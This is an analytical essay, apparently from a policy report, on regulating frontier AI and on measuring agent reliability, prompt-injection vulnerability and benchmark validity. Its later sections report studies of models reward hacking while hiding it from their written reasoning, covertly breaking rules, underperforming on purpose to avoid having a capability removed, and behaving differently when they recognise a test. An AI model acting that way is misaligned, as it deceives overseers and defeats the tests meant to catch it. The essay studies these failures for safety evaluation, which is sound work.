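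Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. He thinks the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that the company is putting its business interests ahead of safety. Sacks had the opposite worry, that the rules would burden start-ups. Both complaints describe recognised forms of regulatory capture, since an established company can gain from a rule that is easy for it to meet or expensive for its smaller rivals.

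An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had advocated them openly since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz replies that a draft bill is what a company is asking for, so circulating a weak one sets a low starting point for negotiation (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic also said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

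The episode is good evidence that a developer privately tried to write the test for blocking its own products, but not that it achieved regulatory capture, because the draft leaked, drew criticism from several sides and has not become law. Self-interest alone also doesn't explain the $10^{25}$ threshold well if McCandlish is right that it would cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors'.

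### Using what developers know

The best argument for involving developers is that only they know how much computing power a model took, which safeguards failed in testing and what the model did inside the company before release. Ziosi and colleagues accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and describe SB 53 as a way to use it, in which companies design the safety practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check the claims. They also point out that premature rules could entrench policies that don't work. AEI similarly argues for starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

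The Claude disclosure supports this. When legislators chose $10^{26}$, only developers had the training figures that would have shown how many of the strongest models it would miss. But the disclosure also shows a drawback of depending on developers. Anthropic did not publish the figures until eleven months after SB 53 took effect, when it decided that doing so was worth the competitive disadvantage.

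Knowing how a model works also doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk the public should accept. Engineers from a laboratory are the right people to ask whether a test can detect a one-in-ten-thousand failure. Whether one in ten thousand is good enough is a question for the people exposed to the failure too. Drafting bodies could separate the two tasks, and several safeguards would help:

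- **Paid seats for the public.** EU law already provides funds for groups representing consumers, workers and the environment to take part in standards work. SB 53 reserves places for labour and public-interest representatives on one body, a fourteen-member group planning a public computing cluster, but its members serve without pay. It creates no such body for safety thresholds.
- **Published dissent.** A committee that settles on a number could publish the alternatives it rejected, the estimated risk under each and the objections of anyone who disagreed. Outsiders could then see what an industry request had cost in safety.
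- **Auditors whom the developer can't choose or dismiss.** Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditor. This would deal with the problem of repeat business that Anthropic's draft leaves open.
- **A right to disclose what is missing.** When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to say so and to state whether its findings depended on it. Readers could at least tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

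Auditors also need access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That is probably more than most laws would currently get them, but the company can change its plan. Access alone also doesn't make a reviewer independent, as delegated certification at Boeing illustrates.

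The public alternative is developing slowly. California has passed SB 813, to license organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, to register AI auditors and set standards for their independence. The auditor registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would go further than any of these laws. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and having a public agency do this would address both staleness and self-interest. But the caps would apply only to research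 inside the laboratory, so an agent already on sale could fail at any rate without breaching them.

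## 2025–2026: measuring how often an AI agent fails

California's proposed caps concern research inside a laboratory. Limiting how often a finished agent fails would first require agreeing on what to count. For an agent that handles an airline's bookings and refunds, at least five things could be counted.

| What to count | Example |
|---|---|
| Task failures | The agent refuses a refund that the customer is owed |
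| Harmful actions | It shows one customer another customer's personal details |
| Inconsistency between runs | It approves the same request three times out of five |
| Sensitivity to rewording | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
| Severity | One mistake costs $20, another wipes out a day's bookings |

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. A count of task failures would record the call as a success. The caller was the real customer, so nobody lost anything, but a stranger who guessed a reference could have gained access the same way.

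Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. To use that definition, they need to know what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody has settled any of these for AI agents. Lincoln Laboratory could take its mix of aircraft encounters from radar records, but an agent may have to handle web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not anticipate.

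### Twelve metrics

In place of a single failure probability, Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Consistency** (four metrics) covers whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** (three) covers how much of the agent's accuracy survives when its tools fail, when data formats change and when somebody rewords the instructions.
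- **Predictability** (three) covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and whether it is more confident when it is right. The third metric combines the two.
- **Safety** (two) covers how often the agent stays within its rules and how bad the violations are.

The metric for consistent outcomes gives each task a score of

$$(2s-1)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and then averages the scores over all the tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails at random, since its operator can learn which tasks to keep away from it. With only five runs per task the metric is a little generous: an agent whose results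 were coin flips would score 0.2 on average, not zero.

The rewording score is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. If accuracy drops from 80 to 72 percent, the score is 0.9. This score can miss a lot because it compares averages. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still 1, even though twenty results changed.

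The two safety metrics combine into

$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits one high-severity violation per 100 tasks therefore gets 0.99, the same as one that commits four minor ones. Aviation's severity classes are much steeper, with each step up making the permitted rate about a hundred times lower. A limit for agents would probably need a separate rate for each level of severity, because a combined score lets an agent make up for a deleted database with fewer small slips.

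### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

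Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each instruction, gave tools a one-in-five chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Overall reliability rose only slightly in two years, far less than accuracy did. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and minimal on GAIA. All the models were fairly inconsistent, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rewording still caused problems, much more for some models than for others.

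Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate noticeably better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, stated confidence did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse. An operator who sent only the low-confidence tasks to a person for checking would therefore miss many of the failures.

Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke the rules in τ-bench much less often, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

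The overall score leaves out both accuracy and safety, so "only slightly more reliable" does not mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024. A model whose accuracy rises from 50 to 90 percent fails a fifth as often, whatever happens to its other scores. A reasonable objection is that enough capability would make measuring reliability separately redundant, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would be true of a perfect agent, but reply that no current model is close to that. The results come from two sets of tasks, with one agent set-up for each, and another AI model judged the safety violations.

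### Newer models and real work

More recent models also fell short when tested on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents completed 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring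 training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, in its summary of Udinmwen (2026), describes the other 75 percent of those coding jobs as failures. That overstates the figure, which includes jobs where the agent needed a hint from a colleague as well as jobs where it broke something. A company deciding whether to let the agent work overnight would need those two counted separately.

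### The time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon from METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's research speed. It is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs a model about eight times on each of a large set of software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In one convenient form the curve is

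$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half.

The horizon has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

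The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks were nearly too easy to measure it precisely. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The same month, METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take a person are estimates.

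Two re-analyses examined how the human task times affect the result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the variation in how fast people work would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

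### Why half the time is no safety limit

Hardly anybody would let an agent run unattended if it failed every second time. The curve can in principle be read at a higher success rate $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a horizon of 40 hours and, for illustration, $\beta=1$, the agent would succeed on 80 percent of ten-hour tasks, 99 percent of 24-minute tasks and 99.9 percent of tasks of just over two minutes. For one failure in a million, the task would have to take a person about a seventh of a second, which is meaningless. It is difficult to read a safety limit off this curve because METR fits it to tasks on which models both succeed and fail, so it provides very little information about rare failures on easy ones.

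Real work seems to be harder than the tasks on the curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because a program can check the answers to METR's original tasks but can't check much office work. METR has started to add tasks that a program can't check. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough.

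A more basic problem is that the time horizon measures ability rather than safety. It counts any unfinished task as a failure, whether the agent stopped and asked for help or deleted the files. A longer horizon can increase the danger, because people will give the agent longer jobs and check the results less often. The horizon could serve as a capability threshold, but it can't show that an agent is safe enough to deploy.

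### Three divided by n

For a safety limit, somebody has to count the harmful failures themselves, and the better the agent, the more trials that takes. Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

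The last column of the table assumes that a trial takes ten minutes and that the tester runs 1,000 at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57 years |

Testing can easily confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a company with enough money could confirm one in a million, but testing for one in a billion is infeasible. Aviation engineers calculate their one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of components instead of testing for it, but nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates.

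Rabanser and colleagues' tests on τ-bench were not designed for this purpose and were far too small for it. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each), the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 2.3 percent.

Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the agent. If it handles a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit means nearly 1,000 harmful failures a day.

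Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 58,000. A tester can allow one failure by lengthening the test to about 4,700 trials. But the tester has to choose the length beforehand, because a developer who can keep adding trials until the agent passes will succeed more often than the test's 5 percent error rate implies.

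### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the work the agent will do, and that the agent stays the same afterwards. All three assumptions tend to be false for AI agents.

A tester short of tasks will run each one several times, but reruns of a task tend to end alike. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the trials are worth roughly

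$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 3,000 trials made up of 600 tasks run five times each. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as 1,000 and the bound is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1. If every rerun ends exactly like the first, they count as 600 and the bound is 0.5 percent. Consistency is a virtue in an agent, but it also means that each rerun reveals less.

A single weakness in a model can also cause failures across different tasks. If a model misreads one date format, every copy of it will make the same mistake for every customer who writes dates that way. The average failure rate may stay low even if thousands of failures happen on the same morning, perhaps after a supplier changes its software.

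An agent's success rate can change with its mix of tasks, even if the agent itself stays the same. By OpenAI's figures, agents that spent 90 percent of their time monitoring training runs and 10 percent writing code to run models would finish about 74 percent of their jobs without help. With the proportions reversed, they would finish about 30 percent.

The effect on a safety bound can be larger. If 30 of the 3,000 clean trials involved deleting files, the overall bound would be one in 1,000, but the bound for deletions alone would be nearly one in ten because there were so few trials. If customers then started using the agent mainly to tidy up their disks, and deletions became a fifth of its work, the tests would no longer rule out an overall failure rate of almost 2 percent. Drone researchers faced a similar problem when they used a model of traffic at 7,500 feet as a guide to flights that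 would mostly happen lower down, but an agent's customers can change the mix of tasks in a week.

Strictly speaking, a new version of the model resets $n$ to zero. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after ten or eleven weeks, so a three-week test for a one-in-a-million failure rate would have taken more than a quarter of the time between releases. A developer could argue that an update was too small to matter and carry the old trials over. Sometimes that will be true, but Boeing made much the same argument when it kept MCAS in its old severity class after letting it move the stabilizer four times as far. Even an unchanged agent works with databases and tools that other people keep changing, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

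Errors in judging the results also affect the measured failure rate. If the judge, human or AI, notices only 80 percent of harmful actions, it takes 3,750 trials with no harmful actions detected to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Other errors, like the wrong answer keys in τ-bench, make a good agent look bad.

### Failures that somebody is looking for

All of this concerns failures that happen by chance. The aircraft in the encounter models flew as they did in the radar records, where no pilot was trying to cause a collision. Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their metrics. But an agent that reads emails and web pages is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in that material and the agent follows them.

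*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one large public measurement, from a contest run by the company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute, the NIST centre CAISI and several AI developers. The contest had 464 participants, a $40,000 prize pool and 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

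After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack.

An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a 0.5 percent success rate matters. If each attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success would be 63 percent after 200 attempts and 95 percent after 600, which matches the $3/n$ rule because 3/600 is 0.5 percent. The average participant made about 585 attempts across all the models. An attacker can also reuse a successful attack on other people's agents, where its chance of success is much higher than 0.5 percent.

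Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, but the bound holds only for attackers with the skills and methods of the 464 participants. The participants knew more than most real attackers would, which supports their description. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier or harder to fool than the versions people use.

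A hijacking rate depends on the attackers as much as on the agent. If beginners succeed in 0.1 percent of attempts and experts in 10 percent, the measured rate is about 1.1 percent when experts make a tenth of the attempts and about 5 percent when they make half, even though the agent hasn't changed. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so there is no sign that the participants were running out of working attacks.

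The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to attacks because it assumes that future attempts are drawn at random from the same pool as past ones, whereas attackers keep what works and read each other's results. Dziemian and colleagues cite defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero, but newer attacks adapted to those defences got past them easily. A developer could test its agent on 3,000 of last year's attacks, see it stop them all and still learn very little about how it would handle next year's.

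Gray Swan therefore repeats the contest with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating the contest keeps the figures current and makes it harder for a developer to prepare for a fixed set of attacks, though a model can go on sale between rounds.

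## 2024–2026: passing the test without being safer

The $3/n$ rule works only if the tester counts every run and the agent behaves in the test as it will in deployment. An agent can meet a threshold without being safer if its developer reports only the best runs, if training has removed the signs of bad behaviour but not the behaviour, or if the agent behaves better because it recognises the test. These are all forms of Goodhart's law, and they can happen without anybody falsifying a result.

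### The best of ten

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share of their contests equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time.

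*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then tested their own private versions on the real site and got large gains from only a few. A company could gain an advantage this way even if its versions were identical.

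Trying ten versions and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and the version with the highest score may really be better. But the highest score also tends to be partly due to luck, and the Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that scores weren't selected for being high. If the ten versions are identical, the apparent improvement is entirely due to luck.

The same selection would weaken a safety test. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials with a clean record. If its developer tests $k$ equally unsafe versions and reports only the best, the chance that at least one gets through is

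$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40 percent for ten versions. A simple defence is to make the developer settle on one version, test that version again on new tasks and count only the second result. This brings the chance back down to 5 percent. Somebody also has to keep a count of the attempts, because a developer that fails in private and returns with another version is again picking the best of several.

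### One model, 70 percent and 100 percent

Even a developer that reports every run has to choose the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it in November 2026, according to the *Results* table of ARC Prize, which runs the test. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

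The two scores come from different software between the model and the game, and ARC Prize accepts both, so the difference is not evidence of cheating. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the setups differ for the model's predecessor, released in September. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

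| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model scored from 17.5 to nearly 100 percent on the same games. It would exceed a 50 percent threshold in nine of the twelve cells. The effort setting affected scores a great deal on the standard setup but hardly at all on the adapted one, where runs also cost less at every effort level.

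The choice of setup also affects comparisons over time. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July, on the standard setup, and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, on the adapted one. The difference is 92 points in under two months. On the standard setup alone, the rise was about 55 points, still a large gain.

OpenAI had objected to the July score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games. The official software was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since the standard setup is better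 for comparing models and the adapted one is closer to what a customer with access to those features would get. When GPT-6 came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised the 99.9 percent.

A company wants a high score when selling a model, but would want a low one if it were trying to stay below a capability threshold. To test against a capability threshold, the tester should use the strongest setup available, since anyone misusing the model will too. To test against a limit on harmful failures, the tester should use the setup customers will have, including the accounts the agent can reach and the actions that need a person's approval. A test run with approvals switched on does not measure the failure rate of an agent sold with them switched off.

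### Secret questions and fixed conditions

One countermeasure is to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. ARC Prize reports top scores only on task sets it has not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one of these sets as fully private and "theoretically free from leakage". The qualifier is warranted because many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers. Testers have to send the questions there, so secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep them.

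Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. Researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. ARC Prize deals with this by having people try its tasks first. At least two members of the public solved each task kept in ARC-AGI-2, the previous edition. That check works for puzzles, but a safety test needs people to agree on whether an action was harmful, which is harder to establish than whether a puzzle has a solution.

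Replacing the test tasks regularly limits the damage from a leak. But the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, which would unintentionally make a fixed pass mark easier or harder to reach. The tester would have to run some older agents on the new tasks to check whether the difficulty had changed.

Fixing the test conditions solves the setup problem, and ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both setups, each clearly labelled. Choosing the setup before anyone has seen a score would be even better, because afterwards everyone knows which choice helps whom. But a fixed setup becomes outdated. Part of the July dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked newer features. If a regulator had written that connection into a rule, the test would have kept measuring a setup that few customers used.

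### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Fixing the questions and the conditions does not help if training has changed what the test can detect. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search that text for signs of trouble, including reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check on a task without doing the task. For example, a model might change a test so that faulty code passes.

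Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, includes an analysis of a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
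| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was discussing its shortcuts much less and apparently taking more of them. Google counted features that tend to accompany hacks rather than the hacks themselves, but if the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned in it fell only from 89 to 80. Someone checking a safety threshold by searching for the terms would have recorded an improvement of more than half.

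Training strengthens whatever earns a better score. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, but it keeps the shortcut's reward only if it does the latter. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

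One small run with one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but it is good evidence that the effect exists and can arise without anyone intending it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes the penalty as accidental and gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep the written reasoning informative. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for that ability existed yet. The model could have passed a safety gate that relied on reading its reasoning without anyone knowing how far to trust that reasoning.

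### Planting the shortcut

A better approach is to measure the behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapted a well-known set of programming tasks by building a shortcut into them. A program automatically detects when a model takes the shortcut, so the result does not depend on what the model writes or on a human or AI judge. Efroni also tested warnings that gave the models different amounts of information about the shortcut. This matters because a warning that works only when it describes the exact exploit is of little use against exploits nobody has thought of.

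The method measures only the shortcuts that the tester planted, so the tester has to assume that they resemble the rest. A model trained on tasks like these might learn to leave planted shortcuts alone and still take others, which would repeat the Google result in a new form.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers detected cheating. A drop in the shortcuts models actually took would be real progress on those tasks, but if the testers relied on models' admissions, the models might be cheating less or just admitting to it less.

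### Evaluators inside the company

Google found the misplaced penalty and reported it publicly. An outsider who saw only the finished model would have had little chance of finding it. This is a strong argument for letting independent evaluators examine the training as well as the model.

Two companies arranged something like this in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees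 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

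Inside access has already proved useful for assessing how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR could compare the public version of the company's August risk report with the private one, which expressed less confidence that the speed-up had stayed below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR then publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic was still below its threshold.

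Anthropic's heavy redactions showed the limits of the arrangement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on evidence that others might have interpreted differently.

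*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules accountants follow would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

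Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement. That disagreement counts against the idea that the ties make METR useless, but the point about authority still stands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. Boeing paid the staff of its delegated unit, which had the FAA's authority. METR's team is more independent than Boeing's unit was, but it has no power to block anything.

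Evaluators need good tests as well as access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability matters because outsiders can't find the mistakes in a measurement that only insiders can carry out.

### When the model recognises the test

An aircraft responds to the same forces in the same way whether or not it is being tested. Its maker may still choose convenient tests, as Boeing did when it simulated a moving stabiliser without the sensor failure that caused the movement. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road because engineers had written software to detect the tests. A language model can learn to detect tests and behave differently in them without anybody programming it to, since it learns from text that includes descriptions of AI tests and from training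 in which test results shape its behaviour.

Evaluation awareness and sandbagging need separate measurements. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, while sandbagging is deliberately doing worse than it could. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition alone does not show that the result is wrong.

Whether a model recognizes a test is easier to measure than how that recognition affects its behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, for instance, uses an automated rater to judge whether the model knew it was in a test. This kind of rater can be used to measure how often a model seems to know, but not what the model would have done if it hadn't known.

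*Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* describes a case in which recognizing the test seems to have made little difference. The researchers took a working agent from an official tutorial and gave it a situation in which it could break an explicit rule while appearing to comply. Gemini 3 broke the rule in 80 percent of runs, and the other models they tried did so in 65 to 100 percent. In some of these runs, Gemini 3 noted that it might be in a test and broke the rule anyway. Recognizing a test can even worsen a developer's results, because a model that thinks the scenario is a game may conclude that nothing real is at stake.

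The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's results comes from a 2025 experiment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI models to refrain from covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the researchers found causal evidence that awareness of being tested lowered the rate and that unawareness raised it. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from o3 recognising the tests.

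An earlier experiment measured deliberate underperformance directly. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems and a document they could read. In one version, the document indicated that a high score would lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when it had a reason to do well and 34 percent when it had a reason to do badly. The experiment shows that the model could underperform on purpose, but because the researchers supplied the motive, it does not show how often models do so when nobody has given them one.

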